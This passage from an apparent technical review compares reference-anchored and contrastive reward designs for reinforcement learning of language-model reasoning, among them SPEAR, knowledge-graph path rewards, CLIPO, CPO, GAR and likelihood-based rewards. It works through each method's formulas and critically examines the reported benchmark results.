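The student's third step is chemically wrong. If the ylide removed a carbon, the product would have nine carbons, so the student's answer doesn't follow from its own reasoning. Li and colleagues nevertheless attribute the failed match to "lexical divergence in the object" and describe the student's terminology as imprecise. The student loses 0.17 compared with a perfect match, but this penalty doesn't reflect the chemical error. A student who correctly wrote that the ylide "transfers a methylene group to the alkene" would also get 1.33, because "transfer methylene group"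 doesn't match "add carbon unit" either. Even "adds a methylene unit" would fail, because the objects have to be identical.

The extraction rule also loses other information. It drops the subject whenever there is an object, so "water oxidizes the alcohol" yields the same milestone as a sentence with the right reagent. It drops negation too, so "does not oxidize the alcohol" becomes "oxidize alcohol". A correct sentence like "the alcohol is oxidized" fails to match because the alcohol is its grammatical subject. On the two enzyme sentences from the BLEU example, SPEAR improves on word overlap by scoring the false sentence 0, since "raise" doesn't match "lower", but it also scores the true paraphrase 0.

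A softer comparison might recognize paraphrases. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a cross-encoder, a model that reads two steps together and rates their similarity $M$ from 0 to 1. A step in a failed attempt earns

$$r = \frac{\max(0,\, M - \lambda)}{1 - \lambda}$$

provided that $M$ exceeds a threshold and the matching reference step lies beyond every step already credited. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.6. Credit only moves forward through the reference, so repeating a step earns nothing. The design is for agents that carry out long tasks. On the synthesis question it would probably credit "transfers a methylene group", but it might also credit "removes a methylene unit" if the cross-encoder gives too little weight to the verb.

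### Results on GPQA

Li and colleagues trained on 348 GPQA questions and tested on 198 others. They added SPEAR to GRPO and to two of its variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. Dr. GRPO corrects a bias related to rollout length, while DAPO changes the limits on each update and skips groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with SPEAR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with SPEAR |
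|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.37 | 40.91 | 29.29 | 31.82 |
| Dr. GRPO | 39.40 | 41.92 | 32.83 | 34.34 |
| DAPO | 40.40 | 42.93 | 30.81 | 32.83 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 41.41 | – | 33.83 | – |

The largest gain, from 37.37 to 40.91 percent, amounts to seven more correct answers. This is no larger than the standard error of about 3.5 points for a single score near 40 percent on a test of this size. Li and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs but report no spread. The scores may instead come from single runs, because every GPQA score in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions, which would seldom happen with averages of three runs.

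Still, all six comparisons favour SPEAR, by three to seven questions. They share the same test questions and two starting models, so they are not independent. The larger tests also favour SPEAR, so a small real benefit seems likely. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B, SPEAR raised accuracy from 92.11 to 93.93 percent on 1,319 school mathematics problems and from 86.98 to 88.36 percent on 1,220 commonsense questions.

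On the science benchmark GPQA, SPEAR has no clear advantage over training on the teacher's solutions (SFT). SFT beat GRPO with SPEAR by one question for Qwen and four for Llama, while the best SPEAR variant beat SFT by three questions for Qwen and one for Llama. SPEAR's advantage is clearer outside science. SFT lowered Qwen's commonsense score from 83.95 to 80.90 percent, while GRPO with SPEAR raised it to 88.36 percent.

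SPEAR also adds little training time. Li and colleagues compared it with process reward models, which are neural networks trained to grade individual steps of a solution. On mathematics, SPEAR made each training step 1.87 percent slower than plain GRPO, while a 7-billion-parameter grader made it 30 percent slower. An 8-billion-parameter grader for several subjects gave about the same GPQA scores as SPEAR (with GRPO, 41.41 percent against SPEAR's 40.91).

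### Which parts of SPEAR matter

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with GRPO, changing one part of the reward at a time. Before this training, the model scores 26.80 on MATH and 25.75 on GPQA.

| Reward | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEAR, weight 0.5 | 30.60 | 31.82 |
| No answer reward | 25.40 | 26.77 |
| No format requirement | 30.00 | 30.30 |
| Weight 0 (no milestones) | 28.40 | 29.80 |
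| Weight 0.25 | 29.40 | 30.30 |
| Weight 0.75 | 29.00 | 32.32 |
| Weight 1 | 28.40 | 30.81 |
| Milestones without order | 28.20 | 29.80 |
| LCS over raw tokens | 28.40 | 29.29 |
| Markers such as "thus" and "wait" | 28.60 | 28.28 |

Removing the answer reward hurts performance the most. A policy rewarded only for resembling the teacher's steps answers two more questions correctly than the untrained model on GPQA and seven fewer on MATH.

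When the reward ignores the order of milestones or uses raw tokens instead of milestones, accuracy is about the same as with no process reward. This suggests that both the abstraction and the order help, although on GPQA the difference is only four or five questions. The five weights from 0 to 1 give 59, 60, 63, 64 and 61 correct GPQA answers, which are too close to establish a best weight. The MATH score is highest at a weight of 0.5 and no better at 1 than at 0.

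Using the wrong kind of milestone can be worse than using no milestones. When Li and colleagues used the mathematics extractor on GPQA with Qwen3-4B, all three training algorithms did worse than with the plain outcome reward. For example, GRPO's score fell to 36.36 percent.

They also varied how much SFT came before reinforcement learning, but only on MATH. Accuracy was highest when 30 percent of the training data went to SFT and declined with larger shares. Li and colleagues suggest that too much SFT reduces exploration, but they didn't measure exploration. Problems used for SFT were unavailable for reinforcement learning, so the decline could instead come from a shorter reinforcement learning stage.

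### Paths through a knowledge graph

SPEAR has to recover relations from prose. A knowledge graph already stores them as triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as "substantia nigra produces dopamine". Several triples joined end to end form a path. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, took paths from the Unified Medical Language System and had a language model write a multiple-choice question around each one. The path then serves as the reference:

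$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}, \qquad R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2\,\text{coverage} + 0.3\,\mathbb{I}_{\ge 2},\; 1.5\big)$$

$T(r)$ is the set of words in the reasoning trace, $T(P)$ is the set of words in the path's entities, and $\mathbb{I}_{\ge 2}$ is 1 if the trace mentions at least two of them. A separate factor lowers the reward for repetitive text. A trace that covers three quarters of the path earns 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2.

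Despite its name, the reward checks neither the relations nor their order. A trace in which dopamine produces the substantia nigra covers the path as well as a correct one. The advantage over comparing the trace with a teacher's prose is that the reference contains only the relevant entities. Kansal and Jha tested that alternative too, using the Jaccard similarity between the words of the trace and those of a solution written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

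$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{|T_{\text{model}}\cap T_{\text{target}}|}{|T_{\text{model}}\cup T_{\text{target}}|}$$

Every word that appears in only one of the texts lowers this score, so it depends heavily on style.

Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward is better than imitating the solution, but their results are mixed. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 3,675 medical questions after reinforcement learning with no prior SFT. All three versions include a reward for the right answer. The untrained model scores 64.98.

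| Training questions | Path | Jaccard | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67.51 | 68.03 | 69.36 |
| 10,000 | 64.24 | 65.74 | 67.56 |
| 24,660 | 68.41 | 65.77 | 70.18 |

The path reward beats Jaccard similarity only with the most data, and the plain answer reward beats both every time.

The results differ after SFT, which by itself gives 70.86 percent. Rewarding only answers raises this to 79.46 percent, and rewarding only path coverage raises it to 79.29. The path reward probably works well alone because each question comes from its path, so naming the path's entities often helps identify the right option. Kansal and Jha got their best result, 82.20 percent, by combining the path reward with a harsher answer reward of 0.1 for right and −1 for wrong. They didn't test Jaccard similarity separately after SFT.

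The combination is hard to interpret, because it reached only 68.03 percent with an ordinary answer reward of 1 or 0. GRPO depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which is 1 in the ordinary version and 1.1 in the harsher one. Such a small change is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference, and it had almost no effect without the path reward (79.46 against 79.54). The runs may have been unstable. Each group had only two rollouts, so the advantages were equally large whether the two rewards differed by a little or a lot.

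A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the best combination reached 83.62 percent, compared with 75.95 percent for SFT alone. Its advantage was largest on questions with five-link paths, even though it was trained only on paths of up to three links. Kansal and Jha don't report results for answer-only reinforcement learning at this size, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the path reward.

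Their reward also lets a wrong answer outscore a right one. A wrong answer with full path coverage earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none of the path's entities earns 0.1. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) prevent this with a correctness gate, which rewards path coverage only when the answer is right. They also cap the path reward at 0.8 and penalize very long outputs, because a long enough output can mention the path's terms by chance.

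### Having a judge match the steps

A large language model can recognize a reworded step more easily than a parser can. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to reason in short symbolic steps, using a method they call Trace-Grounded GRPO. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference solutions and then checked them, and the team kept only those with a correct answer and justified steps. During training, a 235-billion-parameter judge model counted how many reference steps each rollout reproduced, including steps that were merged, split or reworded.

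Let $\rho$ be the share of reference steps matched, and $h$ the share of those matches that rest on invented values or unsupported claims. The main reward is

$$R_{\text{main}} = (1 - 0.5\,h)\times\begin{cases}0.9 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0.8\,\rho & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A bonus covers useful work, including valid steps that the reference lacks:

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = 0.3\,\rho\,u + 0.12\,\rho\,d\,e$$

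Here $u$ is the number of useful steps divided by the number in the reference, capped at 1. The factor $e$ measures valid extra steps, such as checking a result or deriving it another way, and reaches 1 at four steps. The factor $d$ rises from 0 to 1 with the length of the reference, so extra steps increase the reward only on harder problems.

Both parts of the bonus are multiplied by $\rho$, so a rollout gets a bonus for exploring only if it also matches some of the reference's steps. A correct solution that uses an entirely different method has $\rho = 0$ and gets 0.9 with no bonus, however many valid steps it contains. A rollout that matches seven of eight steps but gives a wrong answer can score higher, at 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93.

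The published weights show how much each design rewards agreement with the reference relative to correctness. The scores below leave out format, length and repetition terms and assume the solution has no unsupported steps.

| Design | Right answer, nothing matched | Wrong answer, everything matched |
|---|---|---|
| SPEAR (Li and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Path reward (Kansal and Jha) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
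| Gated path reward (Stephen and Jha) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Trace-Grounded GRPO (Xu and colleagues) | 0.9 | up to 1.22 |

Few rollouts match every step and still get the answer wrong, so the last column gives an upper limit. But two of the four designs can reinforce a failed attempt that follows the reference's route more than a successful attempt that takes a different one.

Step rewards raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 64.5 percent, with rewards for format and answers alone, to 66.1 with partial credit for matched steps and 67.2 with the bonus as well. The benchmarks cover visual mathematics, visual logic, video and school mathematics, but not natural science. The average output also grew from 160 to 207 tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. When Xu and colleagues started from a model that already wrote long explanations, the complete reward raised accuracy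 only from 65.5 to 66.1.

Matching quality matters here, as it did for SPEAR. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 63.5 percent, lower than with no step reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge was enough to reach 66.2 percent.

### Scoring one step at a time

All these rewards arrive after a complete attempt, when the policy may have left the reference's route long before. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Google, score each step separately. They cut an expert's solution into numbered steps and turn each cut into a training example. The policy sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks privately for as long as it likes, and then writes the next step. The reward compares only that step with the expert's:

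$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the total length of their matching blocks. The algorithm finds the longest unbroken stretch that both steps share, then looks for further matches to its left and right. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The reward doesn't score the policy's private thinking, so the policy can reason in its own way. The comparison is also fairer than it would be for a whole solution, because the policy starts from the expert's earlier steps and fewer sensible continuations remain. Giving the policy the title of the next step narrows the options again, and Deng and colleagues found that this helped further.

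The comparison itself still measures similarity in wording. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on web agents, warns that a generic text matcher treats values such as "100" and "1000" as highly similar. If the expert writes "v = 20 m/s", a character-by-character comparison gives the incorrect "v = 200 m/s" a score of 0.95 and the correct "the speed is 20 m/s" a score of 0.55.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

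| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.6 |
| SFT on the written solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting from partial solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity step by step | 27.6 |
| Similarity step by step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Scoring by steps does better than scoring the whole solution, but the margin is uncertain. The published average for the step-by-step method is 27.6, but its individual scores average 26.9, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. At 26.9, it would be almost level with a method that uses the expert's solution without rewarding the policy for resembling it. That method starts the policy near the end of the solution, gradually moves the starting point back, and rewards only the final answer.

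The gain also depends on discarding groups whose similarity scores barely differ. Without this filter, the step-by-step average was 24.7, about the same as with the outcome reward. GRPO magnifies trivial differences in wording when a group's scores are this close, so the filter probably removes a lot of noise.

The larger improvement came in software repair, where Deng and colleagues scored an agent's commands. With the relevant files supplied, their model fixed 14.8 percent of the problems, compared with 5.8 percent for the starting model and 8.4 percent for an existing model trained with SFT from the same base. That existing model came from an earlier project, so differences in training data may explain part of its lower score. Text matching also suits commands better than derivations, because changing a few characters in a command often changes what it does, and a correct command can be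 worded in fewer ways than a step in a physics argument.

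## What do contrastive rewards add by using wrong solutions as well as right ones?

A wrong solution can be almost identical to the reference. *StructReward* (2026) describes a simple way to produce one, in which a strong language model rewrites exactly one step of a correct solution and a program checks that the other steps are unchanged. If the solution has ten steps, the altered version still gets a step-matching F1 score of 0.9, which a correct solution that uses another method would rarely reach.

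A contrastive reward depends on how close the attempt is to wrong solutions as well as right ones. The embedding reward that subtracts similarity to an average explanation is a mild version of this, but an average explanation isn't a wrong one.

### The InfoNCE formula

Several contrastive rewards use InfoNCE, a formula that researchers first used to train encoders. For an attempt $o$, a right solution $o^+$ and wrong solutions $o_j^-$, it gives

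$$C(o) = \frac{e^{s(o,\,o^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(o,\,o^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(o,\,o_j^-)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is a similarity such as the cosine. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the InfoNCE loss is $-\log C$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a difference in similarity has to be to matter. If the attempt is closer to one solution than to another by exactly $\tau$, the first solution's term is $e$ (about 2.7) times as large.

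The following numbers are invented for illustration. Attempt A is very close to the reference but nearly as close to a wrong solution. Attempt B is a little farther than A from the reference but much farther from that wrong solution.

| | Similarity to reference | To wrong solution 1 | To wrong solution 2 | $C$ at $\tau=1$ | $C$ at $\tau=0.1$ | $C$ at $\tau=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
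| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 0.1, A's score is $e^{8}/(e^{8}+e^{7.5}+e^{3})$, or 0.62, while B's is 0.94, so the contrastive reward ranks B first even though plain similarity ranks A first. At a temperature of 1, the two scores are almost equal. At 0.02, both are high, because a response that is only slightly more similar to the right solution than to the nearest wrong one, as A is, still scores well.

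B's higher score means only that B doesn't resemble these two wrong solutions, and B could still be incorrect because of a different mistake.

### GRPO already uses wrong rollouts

Wrong rollouts influence training even without a contrastive reward. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards and no KL penalty, GRPO maximizes the following quantity for each question:

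$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar{s}^{+}-\bar{s}^{-}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, and $\bar{s}^{+}$ and $\bar{s}^{-}$ are the average scores of right and wrong rollouts. A rollout's score measures, within limits, how much more likely the policy is to write it now than when it was sampled. Within a group, every wrong rollout has the same weight, however likely the policy is to repeat it.

The same paper proposes ConSPO, which replaces this difference with an InfoNCE objective. The objective scores each rollout by its average log-probability per token and pushes down more strongly on wrong rollouts with high scores. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.0 with GRPO and 44.4 with ConSPO. Restoring the plain difference while keeping the rest of ConSPO gave 42.7. *ReNCE* (2026) similarly contrasts the best rollouts in a group with the rest.

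However, ConSPO's gain may not come from the extra pressure on likely mistakes. Its temperature is 10, so a wrong rollout whose average log-probability is 0.5 higher than another's gets only $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$ times the pressure. The gain may instead come from removing the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks the updates on very hard and very easy questions. ConSPO uses no reference solution, and its experiments include no science questions.

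### Successful rollouts against failed ones

Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPO*, add a contrastive term to the outcome reward. Their premise is that correct solutions share an underlying logic while mistakes are scattered. A small trainable layer, the contrastive head, turns the policy's internal states for each rollout into an embedding. For each correct rollout, the method picks another correct rollout at random as the right solution. All the remaining rollouts count as wrong ones in the formula. The reward is

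$$r = 1 + \max(0.2\log C,\; -0.5)$$

for a correct rollout and 0 for a failed one. Since $\log C$ is never positive, the contrastive term can only lower the reward. With the scores from the invented example, two correct rollouts with $C$ of 0.62 and 0.94 would get 0.90 and 0.99. Even the largest deduction leaves a correct rollout at 0.5, above every failure.

CLIPO uses the policy's own correct rollouts in place of a stored solution. This makes the method inexpensive, but it also passes on any flaws in those rollouts. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, about one in six correct answers rested on a genuine mistake. CLIPO would use such a rollout as an example of good reasoning. If the mistake were common, rollouts that shared it would look alike and lose little reward.

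Adding CLIPO to GRPO produces small gains. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on school mathematics, from 62.13 to 63.26 over eight benchmarks, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on competition mathematics, from 42.25 to 43.60 over six. On the two benchmarks closest to a test of science, the score rose from 68.19 to 68.64 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fell from 27.71 to 27.58 on TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems. When added to DAPO instead of GRPO, CLIPO raised the eight-benchmark average by only 0.13 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.06.

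Changing the temperature had about as much effect as the method itself. The competition average was 43.60 at a temperature of 0.02 but 42.13 at 0.2, slightly below plain GRPO. Freezing the contrastive head gave 42.63, so most of the gain came from letting the embeddings adapt to the task.

Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CoLVR*, apply the same idea to a model that reasons about images partly in latent states, the internal vectors from which it would normally produce words. The model passes eight of these vectors forward before writing an answer. The reward compares the vectors position by position and averages the similarities, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the group is mixed, one successful sequence serves as the right solution and the failures as the wrong ones, as in InfoNCE. If every rollout succeeds, the reward is similarity to one of them, divided by the temperature.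 If every rollout fails, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{s(o,\,o_j^-)/\tau}}$$

which is higher for latent states that are farther from the failures. Distance from failures doesn't indicate where a success lies, so this case encourages the policy to try something else without favouring anything in particular.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method solved 65.83 percent of maze problems, compared with 60.33 percent for ordinary GRPO and 63.50 percent without reinforcement learning. On jigsaw puzzles, the full method scored 78 percent, the same as without reinforcement learning, while ordinary GRPO scored 76 percent, so the latent reward only avoided a loss. The reward also depended on an earlier stage of contrastive fine-tuning. When Ding and colleagues left that stage out, the maze score was 60.17 percent both before and after reinforcement learning with the latent reward. They also tested general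 visual understanding, but no specifically scientific tasks.

### Predictions with and without the reference

Contrastive Policy Optimization (CPO), from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, contrasts two predictions of the same rollout. The policy first writes the rollout normally. The same model then reads the question with the reference $x^*$ in its prompt and assigns a new probability to every token it had written. The signal for token $o_t$ is

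$$\delta_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, x^*, o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

If a token becomes ten times less likely once the reference is in view, $\delta_t$ is about −2.3.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all continuations from some point in a solution succeed, but only a quarter of those that continue with "plus". Then "plus" is half as common among successful continuations as among all of them. In general, the log of this ratio is

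$$\log g - \log Z$$

where $g$ is the chance of success after the token and $Z$ is the average chance of success at that point. A negative value therefore identifies a token that lowers the odds.

The crucial assumption is that showing the model a reference changes its predictions in the same way as telling it that the attempt will succeed. But a reference shows only one way to succeed, so a token that begins a different valid method may become less likely even though it leads to the right answer just as often.

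The team tested the signal on 500 mathematics problems by resampling 16 continuations from the first token whose $\delta_t$ crossed a threshold. Accuracy fell from 57 percent where the two predictions agreed to about 48 percent after tokens that the reference made ten times less likely. It stayed near the baseline after tokens that the reference made more likely. So $\delta_t$ identifies some bad tokens but not especially good ones.

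CPO adds $0.025\,\delta_t$ to each token's advantage, limited so that it can't cut the original advantage by more than half or change its sign. In a group of four rollouts with one success, the correct rollout's advantage is 1.73, and a token in it with $\delta_t=-2.3$ gets 1.67. If all four fail, GRPO gives no signal, while CPO gives a token with the same $\delta_t$ a weak signal of −0.06.

Xu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems and measured pass@16. CPO beat GRPO over seven benchmarks, by 7.7 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 8.5 with Qwen3-4B-Base. Three repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave averages of 69.4 for CPO and 62.4 for GRPO, with standard deviations below one point. The next table is also for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and includes versions that apply $\delta_t$ only to wrong or only to right rollouts.

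| Training | Average pass@16 | GPQA pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| CPO, wrong rollouts only | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| CPO, right rollouts only | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| CPO, both | 70.2 | 68.8 |

Using only right or only wrong solutions gives most of the gain. The GPQA scores are hard to interpret because random guessing among four options would reach 99 percent in 16 attempts ($1-0.75^{16}$), so a higher score could mean the model is better at science or just that its guesses are more varied. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the difference on GPQA was much larger (78.3 against 56.7), but the same problem applies. The team compared single-attempt scores with GRPO's on two benchmarks, neither of them GPQA, and the advantage was modest on both.

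Unlike CPO, *CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a wrong answer, which allows the closest available test of what a wrong answer adds. It compares a token's probability given the right answer with its probability given a wrong answer taken from a failed rollout. The ratio of the two is near 1 for a filler word such as "therefore", which fits both answers equally well, and further from 1 for a decisive step, which fits only one. CEPO uses this ratio to scale the token's advantage by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25.

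CEPO is most directly comparable to RLSD, an earlier method that uses only the right answer. Across five visual reasoning benchmarks, CEPO averaged 43.43 with a 2-billion-parameter model and 60.56 with a 4-billion-parameter one. RLSD averaged 40.97 (its five scores don't average to the published 40.05) and 58.51, and GRPO averaged 41.17 and 57.43. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions in science and other subjects, CEPO beat GRPO by 3.5 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger one.

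These gains can't be credited to the wrong answer, because CEPO trained with a learning rate five times as high as the other methods. Heakl and colleagues also phased out the contrast over the first 25 of 50 training steps, so the second half was ordinary GRPO at that higher rate. Running RLSD and GRPO at the same rate would take little compute and would show whether the learning rate explains the gains.

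### Comparing gradients with an expert's

Gradient-Aligned Rewards (GAR), by Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, use an expert solution but no wrong one. The idea is that two solutions with similar reasoning should change the model in similar ways if it trained on them. At each token, the method takes the hidden vector $h_t$ from which the model predicts the next token and the gradient $G_t$ of the prediction error with respect to that vector. It multiplies the two element by element and averages over the $T$ tokens:

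$$v(o) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \odot h_t, \qquad b(o) = \cos\big(v(o),\, v(o^*)\big)$$

where $o^*$ is the expert solution. The calculation stops at the model's last layer, so it adds only 8.3 percent to training time.

Zheng and colleagues show that this kind of similarity is approximately the product of two others, one between the solutions' average hidden vectors and one between their average prediction errors. Prediction errors are the differences between the tokens the model expected and those in the text. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so the second factor largely compares which unexpected words the two solutions use. Two solutions could therefore appear to share reasoning partly because they use the same words.

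The reward has a correctness gate:

$$r(o) = \begin{cases}1 + 0.5\,\max\big(0,\; b(o)-\bar{b}\big) + p(o) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ p(o) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the average similarity of the correct rollouts in the group, and $p(o)$ is zero or a negative penalty for bad formatting. Because $\bar{b}$ is subtracted, a rollout earns a bonus only if it resembles the expert more than the average correct rollout does. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the bonus from becoming negative.

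The safe-shaping theorem follows almost directly from this formula. It assumes that the answer checker is right, that the base reward is positive and that the format penalty is considered separately. Under these assumptions, every correct rollout gets at least 1, the same as under an outcome reward, and every wrong rollout gets at most 0.

The theorem bounds the reward, but GRPO trains on the advantage. Zheng and colleagues examined six problems with two known methods and found an average similarity of 0.45 for correct rollouts that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used another. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, three with a similarity of 0.45 and one with 0.13. The average is 0.37, so the first three each earn a reward of 1.04 and the fourth earns 1. After normalization, the first three each have an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. Training then pushes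 hard against a correct solution because it uses a different method, even though the theorem holds.

The effect is much weaker when the group also contains failures. With four wrong rollouts added, the advantages are 1.02 for the expert's method and 0.94 for the other method. The danger is greatest on questions that the policy already answers reliably, where an outcome reward would not change the policy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that unusual correct rollouts can rank lower and describe this as the intended mechanism.

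The theorem also doesn't prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is the most accurate one. In principle, a policy could get a few more answers wrong and still have a higher expected reward because it earns larger bonuses.

The team trained two base models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with written solutions. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct, averaged over ten training runs.

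| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, GAR | 8B, GRPO | 8B, GAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 7.96 | 8.76 | 6.99 | 8.14 |
| HMMT 2026 | 2.42 | 3.18 | 4.24 | 5.15 |
| HMMT 2025 | 3.83 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.83 | 8.50 | 8.00 | 9.17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.31 | 30.88 | 32.83 | 34.85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.17 | 50.58 | 52.44 | 54.72 |

The gains are small but consistent, and ten runs make them more credible than most results for reference-anchored rewards. GPQA scores improved by 2 to 2.6 points even though training used only mathematics. It is unknown whether expert solutions in physics or chemistry would help more. The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on the similarity without the outcome reward than when trained with GRPO.

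### Where the wrong solutions come from

The choice of wrong solutions can decide whether a contrast helps at all. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that solutions to other problems are often too easy to tell apart from the right one, while artificial edits can leave traces that a model learns to detect instead of the error. To train a model that grades steps, the paper instead takes a later step from the same correct solution and treats it as wrong because it comes too early. This avoids artificial wording, but the grader might also mark down a capable solver who validly skips a step.

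Ding and colleagues compared four sources of wrong targets in the fine-tuning stage of CoLVR. Without contrastive fine-tuning, the maze score was 60.17 percent. It fell to 58.33 when the wrong targets were features from other examples. It rose to 60.33 with random noise, 61.67 with images that had an incorrect solution drawn in, and 63.50 with vectors deliberately turned away from the correct direction.

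Training already produces failed rollouts, and they reflect the policy's current mistakes. However, as *StructReward* notes, they may contain several interacting errors, which makes it unclear what to avoid. Its one-step edits isolate the error, but the method uses them in separate error-finding exercises, not in the reward.

In science problems, automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct formula because of its notation. Under an outcome reward, a rollout with that formula loses its reward. CLIPO also treats it as a wrong solution, so other correct rollouts lose reward for resembling it.

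CLIPO can even treat rollouts already marked correct as wrong solutions. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts are correct, seven of them nearly identical and one using a different method. When one of the seven is compared with another, the other five copies appear in the denominator, so $C$ is about 1/6 and the deduction is 0.36. If the unusual solution is no closer to the correct rollout it is compared with than to the others, its $C$ is 1/15 and it gets the maximum deduction of 0.5. Removing this flaw didn't improve accuracy, however. Cui and colleagues tried a version that puts all the correct rollouts in the numerator, so that they don't count against each other. It gained 0.49 points over GRPO on the school-mathematics average, compared with 1.13 for the standard version.

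### When no rollout is correct

Contrasts between correct and wrong solutions are least available on the hardest questions, where correct solutions are rare. CLIPO needs at least two correct rollouts and one failure in a group. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains two or more successes only about 1 percent of the time. GAR doesn't help either, since its gate gives no reward to a wrong answer. CEPO also adds nothing when every rollout fails, because the advantage it multiplies is zero.

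CPO still provides a signal when a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only such groups, and average pass@16 rose from 62.3 to 64.5, although GPQA fell from 70.5 to 69.6. They didn't separate the two kinds of group, so the result doesn't show how much the model learned from the all-wrong ones. *CARE What Fails* (2025) includes a rescue rule to keep updates from vanishing in all-wrong groups. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* instead uses guided fine-tuning to supply successes before reinforcement learning begins.

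The InfoNCE formula doesn't require the policy to produce a correct solution. A stored expert solution could serve as the right one and the other failed rollouts as the wrong ones, which would give every failed attempt a graded score. None of the methods described here uses that combination as a reward, although it would apply to scientific questions that have worked solutions but almost no correct rollouts.

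## Can the probability of the reference answer serve as the reward?

Likelihood-based rewards score only how probable the reference answer is after the policy's reasoning, so they need no worked solution and allow the policy to reason in any way. After the policy writes a rollout, a program replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer, and the policy computes the probability of each token of the reference answer after the reasoning.

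### From token probabilities to a reward

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th of $T$ tokens in the reference answer $y^*$, given the question $q$, the trace $z$ and the earlier answer tokens. VeriFree, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, multiplies these probabilities. The log-probability reward adds their logarithms:

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q, z), \qquad R_{\log} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

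Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the mean instead and subtract $r_0$, the same score computed without any reasoning:

$$R_{\text{RLPR}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t - r_0,\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

JEPO, by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, scores a group of $n$ traces together:

$$R_{\text{JEPO}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q, z_i)\Big)$$

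Each trace's advantage is this value minus the same value computed without that trace. If one trace in four gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and the others give it 0.01, the good trace gets an advantage of 2.4 and each of the others gets −0.3. If each trace were instead rewarded separately with the log-probability it gives the answer, and compared in the same way, the advantages would be 3.7 and −1.2. JEPO therefore penalizes failed traces less than separate rewards would when another trace in the group has succeeded.

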